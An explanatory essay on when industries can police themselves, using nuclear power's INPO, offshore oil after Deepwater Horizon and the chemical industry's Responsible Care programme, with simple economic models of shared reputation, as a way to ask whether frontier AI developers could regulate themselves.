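# When an industry can police itself: the shared-fate conditions and whether AI developers meet them

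## The argument and the nuclear industry it comes from

In industry self-regulation, companies in the same industry set up a private body that writes rules for them, checks whether they follow the rules, and pressures those that don't. It is an open question whether this could work for the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. People who think it could often cite the American nuclear power industry, whose operators have inspected and graded each other's reactors since the early 1980s.

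The general argument behind the precedent is that self-regulation works when an accident at one firm harms every firm, when there are enough firms that none of them dominates, and when the technology changes slowly enough for rules to be worth writing. The nuclear industry fits some of these conditions well and one awkwardly, and the utilities also had some advantages that the argument doesn't cover.

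A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, run or funded by an industry, that sets and enforces rules for its members. A supervised SRO does this under a government agency that can approve or overturn its decisions. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a supervised SRO for US brokers, writes rules for its several thousand member firms, examines the firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

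A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. An industry has shared fate when an accident at one firm imposes serious losses on the others. The spillover is the loss, or sometimes the gain, that the accident brings to each rival.

AI already has some self-regulation in a loose sense. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which AI rules are feasible once a model is in use, lists four examples: the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers; companies' own safety policies; the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023; and voluntary use of a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. None of these has legal force. A self-regulatory body can bind its members, but not a company that stays out or someone who downloads an openly released model and modifies it. Nuclear power never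 had this gap, because nobody can run a commercial reactor in the United States without a federal licence, so everyone knows who the members ought to be.

Despite that difference, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons for AI consortia from industry-led safety work, four from aviation and four from nuclear power.

### After Three Mile Island

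In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident cost billions of dollars in plant losses, clean-up and litigation. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, and its first recommendation went to the industry. The commission wrote that the new federal regulator should prescribe strict standards, but that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

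*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the national commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives one of the fullest public accounts of how INPO works. The commission was looking for a model that offshore drillers could copy. INPO is a non-profit company whose president answers to a board made up mainly of utility chief executives, so the people under inspection are formally in charge of the inspectors. It works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. An agreement between the two bodies describes their work as "mutual and complementary activities".

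In 2010 INPO covered all 26 utilities in the industry, which ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. It had about 400 employees, around 60 of them on long-term loan from member companies, and a budget of $99 million, or a little under a million dollars per reactor. Each utility paid according to the number of reactors it owned. INPO matched industry salaries, which public agencies usually can't do, and the commission thought this was why INPO had avoided the shortage of expertise common among government inspectors.

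### How INPO enforces its standards

INPO sends a team of about 20 people to inspect each site every 24 months. A third are INPO's permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers who join for that one visit and cannot come from the company under inspection. The team spends two weeks on data the site sends in advance, two weeks at the plant, a week writing up, and perhaps another week going through the results with INPO's president. The inspectors watch operators handle emergencies on a simulator and, where they can, observe startups and shutdowns. They don't use a checklist, because INPO doesn't want plants to tick boxes. The plant must reply in writing with what it will do about each problem, and INPO monitors poor performers more closely or arranges for other utilities to send help.

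Only utility chief executives and site managers see INPO's assessment results. When INPO learns something on a visit that other plants could use, it posts the lesson on a members' website without naming the site.

INPO then gives every site a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. At a conference it holds each year, usually in November, its president tells the chief executives every site's grade in a private room. In 2010 about 40% of sites got a 1, between 40 and 50% got a 2, and most of the rest got a 3 or a 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 must explain it to the others there and then. At the dinner, in front of all the guests, INPO names only the plants that got a 1. A former chief nuclear officer told the commission's staff that being named was like winning an Academy Award.

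Utility executives describe embarrassment in front of their peers as the part of self-policing that works. Michael Morris was chairman of American Electric Power, which owned dozens of power plants but only one nuclear site, Cook. In 2010 he said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* that he always knew what was going on at Cook's two reactors but was less clear about a pair of his coal units, which nobody was going to quiz him about in front of his peers.

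Utilities have a financial reason, as well as the fear of embarrassment, to seek high INPO ratings. Reactor owners insure their own sites against damage, decontamination and lost power through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its policyholders, and sites with top ratings pay lower premiums. NEIL's staff can visit INPO's office at least once a year to look at the ratings, but they get no copies. A utility that quits INPO must promptly tell NEIL and show how it will get equivalent oversight elsewhere. No utility has ever tried this, and the commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss cancelling the policy of any that did.

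The last step is to go outside the industry. INPO meets the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and notifies the agency if it has found serious problems at a particular plant. Unlike INPO, the NRC can fine the owner, order the reactor to shut down or revoke the licence.

### Peach Bottom

The usual evidence for INPO's influence is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that Philadelphia Electric operated. In the commission's account, INPO inspectors reported pervasive problems from December 1984 on, their concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant, INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Letters and memos from the time support the end of this account much better than the beginning.

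The most useful of them is a letter of 11 January 1988 from Zack Pate, INPO's president, to a committee of the utility's board. The utility's president forwarded it to the NRC later that month (Austin, 1988). According to Pate, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" in December 1984 and told the chief executive. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating. It raised the rating to 4 in October 1986. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, and Pate gave the reason as "reports of operators sleeping on shift".

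Those reports came from six General Electric engineers, not from INPO. Philadelphia Electric had hired them in late 1986 to sit in on shifts and make the control room more professional. They complained to the company's management, got nowhere, and went to the NRC. Stello (1988), writing as the agency's top staff official, likewise wrote in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that the NRC received information in March 1987, checked it and then acted.

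So INPO knew for more than two years that the plant was badly run. It gave the plant its worst grade, a 5, and the plant kept running. The commission writes that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but in 1985 it evidently didn't. Sleeping operators don't appear in Pate's chronology until after the shutdown. The NRC was no quicker to act. Its staff criticised Peach Bottom's management in a 1986 report, and its chairman met the chief executive privately that November to express concern, but the reactors stayed on until the engineers came forward.

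INPO also had trouble getting the facts afterwards. In December 1987 the company refused to let it read the file from an internal investigation. Pate telephoned the chief operating officer and argued that INPO had "an inherent right to know the relevant facts". After a long conversation, he got permission for one INPO manager to read the file at company headquarters. It was a stack of interview records about seven inches thick, in which witnesses described rubber-band fights, video games on the control room computers, and a time when everybody in the control room was asleep.

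INPO responded impressively. It had already given the plant another 5 in September 1987. In his letter, Pate called the affair "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", traced it to headquarters, and pointed out that the shift staff and the plant manager had been punished while nobody in the corporate office had. He asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, to the other utilities that owned shares in the plant, and to the chairman of the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to a chronology by TMIA, a local campaign group. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records that in March the company announced a new president and the coming retirement of its chief executive. In August the NRC imposed the largest fine in its history, $1.25 million, which the company decided not to contest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The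 Nation* (1988).

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says INPO orchestrated the removals by "leaking damning information" to the regulator. "Leaking" seems the wrong word, at least for the January letter, since Pate openly asked the company to pass it on. But Trout is largely right about the mechanism. INPO got its way by making sure the insurer, the co-owners and the government all read the same severe criticism, when the government had already closed the plant.

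### How much of the improvement is INPO's

American reactors improved after Three Mile Island. They ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time in the three years before 2010, according to Claims Journal, whose interviewees gave INPO much of the credit. The commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns per year and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s.

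But a lot else changed over the same years. Within a year of the accident, the NRC brought in its own action plan, with redesigned control rooms and more operator training. It also inspected plants more often and demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of emergency shutdowns. And since every utility joined INPO, there are no reactors outside it to compare with.

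Some of the rise in output has a different explanation, the deregulation of electricity markets. From the late 1990s on, states opened their markets and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to compete. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) found that generation at those reactors rose by about 10 percentage points. A reactor that runs more of the time is not necessarily safer, although the two often go together because safety problems tend to cause shutdowns.

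The Union of Concerned Scientists has at times faulted both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can judge it impartially. The commission is cautious about INPO's effect, saying that INPO "does appear" to have helped and that the industry reached its milestones "in part" through INPO's work. INPO probably helped, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

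### Hostages of each other

The classic explanation for why utilities put up with all this comes from Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book that draws on well over a hundred interviews. After Three Mile Island, the utilities realised that the public and politicians would judge them all by the worst operator. A careful company could lose its reactors because of a careless one in another state. Rees says, in a line the commission quotes, that the utilities came together "in reaction to a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities", and Morris said more bluntly that "we sink or swim together".

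Rees calls what followed "communitarian regulation" and devotes a chapter to "industrial morality". In this account, INPO not only catches violations but also spells out what a responsible plant manager or control room operator does, and it relies on people caring what others in their trade think of them.

Officials whom Rees interviewed remembered each utility before 1979 as "an island unto itself". The utilities already shared a fate then, and a 1975 law had even made them share the cost of a very large accident, through premiums they would pay only after it happened. But they founded INPO only after a reactor had melted and a presidential commission had told them to change.

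A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to keep quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both sides began to come out in court. As Trout recounts, other reactor owners pressed the two to settle, and they abruptly did. The utilities wanted to protect the industry's name, as they did in INPO's grading room, but here that motive led them to suppress information about safety.

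### Could oil companies do the same?

After an explosion on a drilling rig working for BP killed 11 people and caused the largest oil spill in US waters, the Deepwater Horizon commissioners wanted to know whether the oil industry could create its own version of INPO.

They saw good grounds for it. The spill had hurt companies that had nothing to do with it, and in their view the industry's reputation, "and perhaps its viability", depended on its worst performers. Oil companies could easily afford to fund an inspectorate. They drilled on federal property, so the government could make membership a condition of a lease. And the government would never match the industry's technical knowledge on its own.

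But offshore oil was a different sort of business. Reactors sit at a limited number of fixed sites and use a few known designs, under detailed public regulation from construction onwards. Rex Tillerson, then chief executive of ExxonMobil, told the commission that his industry kept moving to new places and environments, with "all kinds of technologies being introduced". He accepted that drillers could borrow INPO's principles, such as sharing good practice and assessing competence, but seemed to doubt that the whole model would carry over. He was speaking for a company that the new body would inspect. Oil companies also ranged from global giants to small independents, which made them less cohesive than the utilities, and they worried that cooperating on safety would expose them to antitrust claims. Michael Bromwich, the head of the federal offshore drilling agency, warned that companies might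 not want inspectors from rival firms to see confidential technology.

The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) raises another difficulty. The company that leases a well relies on many contractors, each with its own training and safety practices, to drill, cement and monitor it. An inspectorate that dealt only with the oil companies would miss many of the people doing the work.

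The commission recommended a safety institute anyway, with changes. It insisted that the American Petroleum Institute (API), which already wrote the industry's technical standards, should not run it, because API was also the industry's chief lobbyist. One industry representative told the commissioners that API's proposed safety standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", meaning a level that almost every operator could already meet. So an industry's standards can be weak even when a well-funded body of experts writes them.

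### The three conditions

The conditions listed at the start of the argument roughly follow from comparing the nuclear industry with the oil industry, though they have different origins and some are better supported than others.

The **spillover** condition is that an accident at one firm must seriously harm the others. This is Rees's thesis, and the commission makes the same point about industries in general, saying that they often set up self-policing bodies because their leaders recognise that one member's misstep has "significant repercussions for them all". Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, applies the argument to frontier developers, arguing that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. This condition is the best supported of the three, though the utilities acted on it only after an actual disaster.

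**Number of firms.** There must be enough firms that none dominates. This condition has no obvious source, but the nuclear case suggests the reasoning behind it. Davis and Wolfram note that most reactor companies owned only one or two reactors for the industry's first four decades. Any single utility was therefore one member among many, and INPO could risk offending it. Philadelphia Electric could not have brought INPO down by withholding its dues, though a member that supplied a third of the budget might have.

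The commission drew almost the opposite lesson from the same industry. It thought that nuclear power's small, cohesive membership had made INPO easier to create, and that the oil industry's size and variety would be an obstacle. Both readings could be right. Members need to be numerous enough to outvote an offender and few enough to know each other's business. The 26 utilities met both conditions, but one successful case can't show how small or large a membership can be before self-policing fails. Rees's account of the separate baronies also implies that INPO produced some of the cohesion the commission admired, and that part can't have been a condition for INPO's creation.

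The **stable technology** condition requires designs to change slowly enough that rules stay useful. It comes from Tillerson's testimony and the commission's contrast between known reactor designs and a changing drilling industry. The condition surely holds for rules about hardware, but much of what INPO inspects isn't hardware. Its teams look at training, at how managers respond to bad news, and at whether a plant fixes the problems it finds. The worst failings at Peach Bottom had little to do with reactor design, and an inspector could have recognised them in almost any industry.

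### What the list leaves out

The utilities had at least three other advantages. One was a government that could act when INPO couldn't, as Peach Bottom shows. Trout, drawing on later work by Rees and Neil Gunningham, adds that the standing threat of tougher regulation may be what keeps the utilities committed to policing themselves. The commission insisted that self-policing supplements government but cannot replace it. It cited a voluntary programme from 2004 under which the Securities and Exchange Commission left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The agency's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it four years later, during the financial crisis.

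The commission also reported that between 2004 and 2009 the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in US waters than in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. It attributed this to differences in culture and regulation. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributed, but it makes it hard to believe that a company's own attitude to safety determines its safety record wherever it works.

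Insurance was another advantage. Before Three Mile Island, reactor operators already had liability insurance from a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, and it didn't prevent the accident. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals are better than ordinary insurers at getting an industry to act together. NEIL is a mutual, so its policyholders own it. When one of them has an expensive accident the others pay, which gives them a reason to care about each other's INPO grades. That's plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from one industry, and NEIL arrived at the same time as INPO and a much tougher NRC, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

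The remaining advantage, and the most important for any comparison with AI, is that the utilities hardly competed with one another when they founded INPO. They were regulated monopolies, each with its own territory, and their returns barely depended on how efficiently they ran their plants. A utility could lend its best engineers to a struggling neighbour without helping a rival. Bromwich worried about trade secrets among the oil companies, but the utilities had few to protect.

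*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) uses something close to a natural experiment to study what happens to safety when reactor owners have to compete. When states opened their electricity markets, about half of the country's reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies that sold power at market prices, while the other half stayed as they were. Some policymakers had warned that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

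Hausman used a method called difference-in-differences. If S is the average number of unsafe events at the reactors that changed hands, and U the average at those that didn't, the estimated effect of the sale is

(S after − S before) − (U after − U before).

Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of anything that was changing at all reactors at the time, such as new NRC rules. She also controlled for plant size and technology. She measured fires, workers' radiation exposure, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction.

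Safety did not get worse at the reactors that changed hands, and if anything it improved, even though they were generating more power. The estimates were noisy because unsafe events are rare. Hausman's explanation is that a reactor, once built, costs little to run, so in a competitive market it earns a great deal for every hour it operates and nothing while it is shut. Its owner therefore has good reason to avoid any incident that might lead to a long shutdown. That incentive was weaker when regulated prices let utilities recover their costs.

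The improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) redid the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and method. The effect shrank considerably, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. But the dispute is over whether competition made reactors safer, and neither side found that it made them more dangerous. INPO also kept all its members through the change; the commission reported in 2011 that no utility had ever left.

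Hausman's finding is reasonably good news for anyone who fears that self-regulation and competition are incompatible, but it has serious limits, several of which she raised herself. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she had to assume that it rises and falls with the number of small incidents. Her explanation also depends on a regulator strong enough to shut an unsafe plant, because without one an owner could skip repairs and keep selling power. Even with such a regulator, an owner about to close a plant for good might skip them. All the reactors she compared belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC, so the study can't show how competition would have affected safety without those two bodies.

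Competition was also mild. Reactors mostly compete with coal and gas plants that cost more to run, and the electricity they sell is the same as everyone else's. An owner who shuts a reactor for a month of repairs loses a month's profit but still has a market when it restarts. No other utility can use that month to build something that makes the reactor obsolete.

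## Why a shared threat leads rivals to police each other, and when it does not

The utilities depended on each other's safety, which gave them what economists call a commons problem. A commons is something that many people use and nobody owns, such as a fishery. Each boat owner keeps the whole value of an extra catch but bears only a little of the damage to the stock, so the owners tend to overfish. For reactor operators, the shared resource they could use up was the public's willingness to live with reactors.

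The business-school researchers Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett call this a reputation commons, meaning a reputation that all firms in an industry share because outsiders cannot tell careful firms from careless ones. Barnett and King recount in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that the US government could not work out which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. Sometimes outsiders don't try to tell firms apart, and activists often target the most famous company instead of the worst one. Yue and Ingram add in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* that people remember extreme cases best, so one catastrophe can outweigh years of uneventful operation at every other firm.

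When firms share a reputation, they are all better off if everyone takes precautions, so they have a joint reason to set up a body to enforce them. But a firm that skips its own precautions saves their full cost, while its rivals bear much of the damage from its accidents. Each firm therefore has a private reason to free ride, which means benefiting from other firms' precautions without paying for its own.

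### The bargain in numbers

A small model shows when the joint reason is strong enough to support an industry body. Suppose an industry has n firms of equal size. Each can take a precaution that costs c and lowers its own chance of a serious accident by d. An accident costs the firm L and each of its rivals s, the spillover.

A firm acting alone counts only its own expected saving, which is the fall in the probability times the loss. It takes the precaution if

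dL ≥ c.

If an industry body makes everyone take the precaution, each firm saves dL on its own accidents and another ds for each of its n − 1 rivals, whose accidents have also become less likely. Every firm gains from enforcement if

d(L + (n − 1)s) ≥ c.

The industry body matters when the precaution's cost, c, lies between dL and d(L + (n − 1)s). Firms would take a cheaper precaution without enforcement, and a more expensive one would leave them worse off even if they all complied.

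In a hypothetical industry of five firms, the precaution costs each firm $0.4bn and cuts its chance of an accident by two percentage points (d = 0.02). An accident costs the firm responsible $10bn and each rival $5bn. A firm acting alone would spend $0.4bn to save an expected 0.02 × $10bn = $0.2bn, so it won't take the precaution. If all five comply, each spends $0.4bn and saves an expected 0.02 × ($10bn + 4 × $5bn) = $0.6bn, a net gain of $0.2bn.

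But a firm does even better if the other four comply and it doesn't, because it saves $0.4bn and takes on only $0.2bn of extra expected loss. The table shows each firm's gain or loss compared with an industry in which nobody complies.

| Firms that comply | Each complying firm | Each shirker |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +$0.2bn | – |
| 4 | +$0.1bn | +$0.4bn |
| 3 | 0 | +$0.3bn |
| 2 | −$0.1bn | +$0.2bn |
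| 1 | −$0.2bn | +$0.1bn |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A firm is $0.2bn better off shirking, whatever the others do. The body therefore has to threaten an expected penalty (the actual penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught) of more than $0.2bn. If inspectors catch half of all shirkers, the penalty must exceed $0.4bn. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed $2bn, which is a lot for a voluntary association to demand from a member that can resign.

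The table also shows that a body can survive some free riding. Four firms that tolerate one shirker are still better off than if the arrangement collapsed, though three only break even.

With the other figures unchanged, joint enforcement pays only if the spillover, s, is above $2.5bn. The spillover can even be negative, because customers may leave the firm that had the accident and go to its rivals. If each rival gains $1bn from an accident (s = −$1bn), the joint benefit falls to 0.02 × ($10bn − $4bn) = $0.12bn. That is less than a firm would save by acting alone and far below the $0.4bn cost, so the firms have no reason to police each other.

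When firms decide whether to police each other, they count harm to the public only if it leads to lawsuits, lost sales or new laws. An industry can therefore be right that enforcing a precaution isn't worth it for its firms, even when the people living next to its plants would want it enforced.

### Why identical firms may behave differently

A second disaster in a year may hurt an industry far more than the first, but the simple model treats each accident as equally damaging. *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects* (Baniak and Grajzl, 2012) allows later accidents to do more damage and examines how identical firms behave when no industry body exists.

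In their model a precaution costs C and removes the risk of an accident completely. A firm that skips it has an accident with probability P and then expects to pay L, which here means legal damages only. If there are j accidents in the industry, every firm, guilty or not, also suffers a reputational loss of

½αj² + βj.

The positive numbers α and β measure how harshly outsiders react, and the squared term makes each additional accident more damaging than the last. A firm weighs the net cost of the precaution, C − PL, against the reputational damage it would avoid. Baniak and Grajzl prove that all firms take precautions if C − PL is below P(½α + β), and that none do if it is above P(½α + β + αP(n − 1)). Between these two thresholds, some firms take precautions and others don't, even though all the firms are identical.

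Invented figures can illustrate the mixed case. Five firms each face a 10% risk of an accident if they skip the precaution, which has a net cost of $0.25bn. One accident costs every firm $2bn in reputation and two cost every firm $6bn (α = 2, β = 1). In equilibrium, two firms take the precaution and three don't. The precaution is worth $0.26bn to each careful firm, because it has three careless rivals and a further accident would be especially damaging. It would be worth only $0.24bn to each careless firm, which has two careless rivals. The careful firms are in effect compensating for the others' carelessness. Yet all five would prefer universal compliance, because each expects to lose $0.66bn in reputation and they could prevent that loss for $0.25bn each. An industry body could therefore benefit them all by securing compliance, though Baniak and Grajzl leave such bodies to future work.

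Outsiders may not react in this way. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a case study of European chlorine companies, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, which in the usual economic sense means that the worst member sets the level for everyone. If a single accident is enough to ruin the industry, a firm gains a great deal from being careful when its rivals are careful, but little when they are careless, since they will probably ruin the industry anyway. One firm's carelessness then makes others less careful instead of prompting them to compensate, but care spreads too. Firms may therefore need assurance that their rivals are being careful more than they need punishment. Reactor operators after Three Mile Island seem closer to this case, which would help explain why they were so willing to lend engineers to the weakest plants.

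Baniak and Grajzl also compare what firms do with what would be best for society. Firms often pay less than the harm they cause, because they go bankrupt or because victims don't sue. A shared reputation can then make up for weak liability and push firms to take precautions that society wants. It can also push them to spend more on a precaution than the accidents it prevents would cost everyone. Such overspending is a real possibility for minor hazards that frighten people, but much less of a worry for catastrophes, where the harm far exceeds what a company could pay.

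### Which firms join, and which of them comply

Lenox (2003) argues in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that a profit-seeking firm will choose between collective policing and behaving well by itself according to what outsiders can see. If customers and campaigners can judge each firm's record, a clean firm can use its record to win business and doesn't need its rivals. If they can't, a firm gains little from good conduct. Publishing its own figures may not help, because nobody has comparable figures for its competitors, and campaigners may attack the only company that has disclosed any. Firms can then improve the industry's reputation only by acting together. The threat of new regulation also gives firms a reason to police each other, because a law usually binds clean and dirty firms alike.

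But a trade association has few ways to punish a member, which can leave if it dislikes the punishment. In the United States, antitrust law stops members from acting together to boycott an offender or charge it higher prices, and even fines may attract the authorities' attention.

So Lenox expects companies in an industry to fall into four groups. Leaders join and comply. They tend to be large companies that do most of their business in the industry, so they get enough of the benefit to keep complying even when others shirk. Laggards join for the respectability and change nothing. Free riders stay out and do nothing. Loners stay out but behave well, sometimes because joining would associate them with members that behave badly.

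In his view, laggards do more damage than free riders because they make membership meaningless as a sign of quality. The association can remove them by checking its members and expelling those that fail. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes covering more than 4,000 US firms. Programmes with a history of expelling members had avoided attracting the worst polluters, and the less successful ones had no such history. The theory would predict this pattern, but four programmes are too few to prove that expulsion caused it.

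Free riders are harder to deal with, since an association can't expel a firm that never joined. Leaders can lobby the government to make the standard compulsory, but then it largely stops being self-regulation. Or they can try to make membership a trustworthy mark of quality, so that the public rewards only members. If this worked completely, members would no longer share a reputation with outsiders, and would lose much of their reason to care how outsiders behave.

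### The chemical industry after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Chemical companies everywhere suffered for it. A Dow Chemical vice president later said the industry had learned that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". Insurers became reluctant to cover almost anything involving chemicals. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

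In October 1989 the industry's US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe its ten principles and six codes, which contain more than 100 management practices. The codes covered what companies should organise but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction" in waste but let each firm decide how much. Members graded their own progress once a year, the chief executive signed the form, and nobody outside the company had to check it. The association had never expelled anyone for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". INPO, by contrast, sent inspectors to plants and graded them.

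Barnett and King used share prices to find out whether chemical firms really did share a fate and whether the programme changed it. They collected 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, each of which had injured or killed someone, and followed the shares of 735 companies with chemical operations. For each company they estimated how its shares normally moved with the market over roughly the previous year. The abnormal return on a given day is then

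actual return − (a + B × market return),

where a and B come from that earlier period. They added up the abnormal returns over the five days after each accident. If a rival's shares fell further than the market could explain, they took that as the spillover.

Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%. After the launch, it was negligible.

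Small losses to each rival can add up to a large loss across an industry. Over the whole period, a typical accident cost the company responsible about 1.4% of its share price and a rival in the same line of business about 0.15%. If the firms were equal in size, s would be roughly a ninth of L. In an industry of 100 such firms, the rivals' combined losses would be more than ten times the loss to the firm that had the accident. A precaution could therefore be an excellent investment for the industry even if it were a poor one for each firm alone.

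The evidence is weaker than the number of companies suggests. Only 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal, so the rise from 0.3% to 1.1% depends on very few accidents. Barnett and King excluded Bhopal itself because it was so extreme, which means their figures cover the aftermath of fires and leaks that typically injured a few workers. Their models explain only 1 to 2% of the variation in returns, which is normal for five-day share movements but shows how noisy the returns are. They take no position on whether losses this size drove firms to regulate themselves, but they think fear of much larger accidents played a part.

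The fall after 1989 could have had other causes. Memories of Bhopal may have faded, though Barnett and King tested for the passage of time and found no significant effect. From 1987 a public government database also recorded each plant's toxic emissions, which may have helped investors tell companies apart. But the pattern of the fall points to the programme. Before 1990, an accident at an association member hurt other firms by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. That difference disappeared once the programme began. If investors had simply become less worried about accidents in general, the effect should have shrunk for accidents at members and non-members alike.

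Members got no special protection in return, and their shares fell as much as anyone's when another company had an accident. They had supported something that benefited the whole industry, including firms that contributed nothing, which free riding should make impossible. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, followed chemical firms over ten years and reached a compatible conclusion. The firms' pattern of membership fitted a wish to sustain a generally useful institution better than a wish for benefits that only members could get.

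### Safer plants or calmer neighbours

Responsible Care could have reduced spillovers by making members' plants safer or by persuading people to worry less about them. Barnett and King lean towards persuasion. Members ran thousands of plant tours, warned local officials about hazards and coordinated their response when something went wrong, and the association spent millions on advertising. Barnett and King didn't measure this communication directly, so their explanation is partly a guess. The explanation is not necessarily cynical, because neighbours who know what a plant does and how it prepares for emergencies have better grounds for staying calm.

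The pollution data show little sign that members did better than non-members. King and Lenox tracked toxic emissions at 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and comparing each plant with others of its size and type. Dirtier firms were more likely to join. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a longer period and a different method and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

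The programme may, however, have reduced accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 members' plants, a cut of 69.3%. Yet in the raw figures, members had more accidents than non-members, with 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12 (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*). Members may have had more dangerous plants to begin with, so the researchers looked for something that would push a firm to join without affecting its accidents. They chose the share of hazardous air pollutants in the firm's pollution. The law already required firms to cut these pollutants, so the programme's pollution pledge cost little extra for firms that emitted a lot of them.

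The resulting estimate implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-members. That is a large difference to accept on the basis of one statistical method, and the effect is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply. Matching members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics instead gives an estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants. This smaller figure seems safer to rely on, and it would still be a worthwhile improvement.

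The programme could plausibly have reduced accidents but not pollution. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, so a firm already has almost enough reason to prevent one, and some of the remedies are cheap. Chief executives had to sign safety reports and face their peers at regional meetings, which may have been enough to get their attention. Cutting pollution often meant buying new equipment to remove chemicals that no law restricted. In the simple model, dL was already close enough to c for accidents that gentle pressure could close the gap, but it was far below c for pollution.

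In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King worries that programmes like this one may gain "undue credence" with the public and regulators. He says in Tuck's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the association took the criticism seriously, changed the programme's leadership, and brought in outside verification and a system for disciplining members. Third-party certification became compulsory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

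Rivals have sometimes policed each other effectively. Yue and Ingram describe the New York Clearing House Association, through which the city's commercial banks settled payments. In a panic, one bank's failure could start a run on the rest. The association inspected its members, punished imprudent ones and could exclude them, and Yue and Ingram credit it with limiting the damage that panics spread from bank to bank. They also credit the banks' history of working together and a close-knit community in which it was hard to hide. These banks competed for the same depositors, so competition alone doesn't rule out effective policing. Clothing companies in California had no such history when the discovery of a sweatshop in 1995 disgraced their industry. Some tried to form an anti-sweatshop alliance, but their competitors suspected a commercial trick and the efforts failed.

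### When success weakens the motive

If Responsible Care did stop one firm's accident from hurting the others, it also removed part of the firms' reason for having the program. Suppose good public relations cut the spillover in the invented five-firm industry from $5bn to $2bn. The joint benefit of the precaution is now 0.02 × ($10bn + 4 × $2bn) = $0.36bn, less than its $0.4bn cost. The firms would do best to keep the public relations and drop the precaution, even though an accident would be just as dangerous to the people nearby.

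King and Lenox attributed this weakness to what the firms were protecting. Fishermen who overfish run out of fish regardless of public opinion. Chemical companies that pollute suffer mainly if people notice and object, so their association can protect them by changing people's opinions without reducing the pollution.

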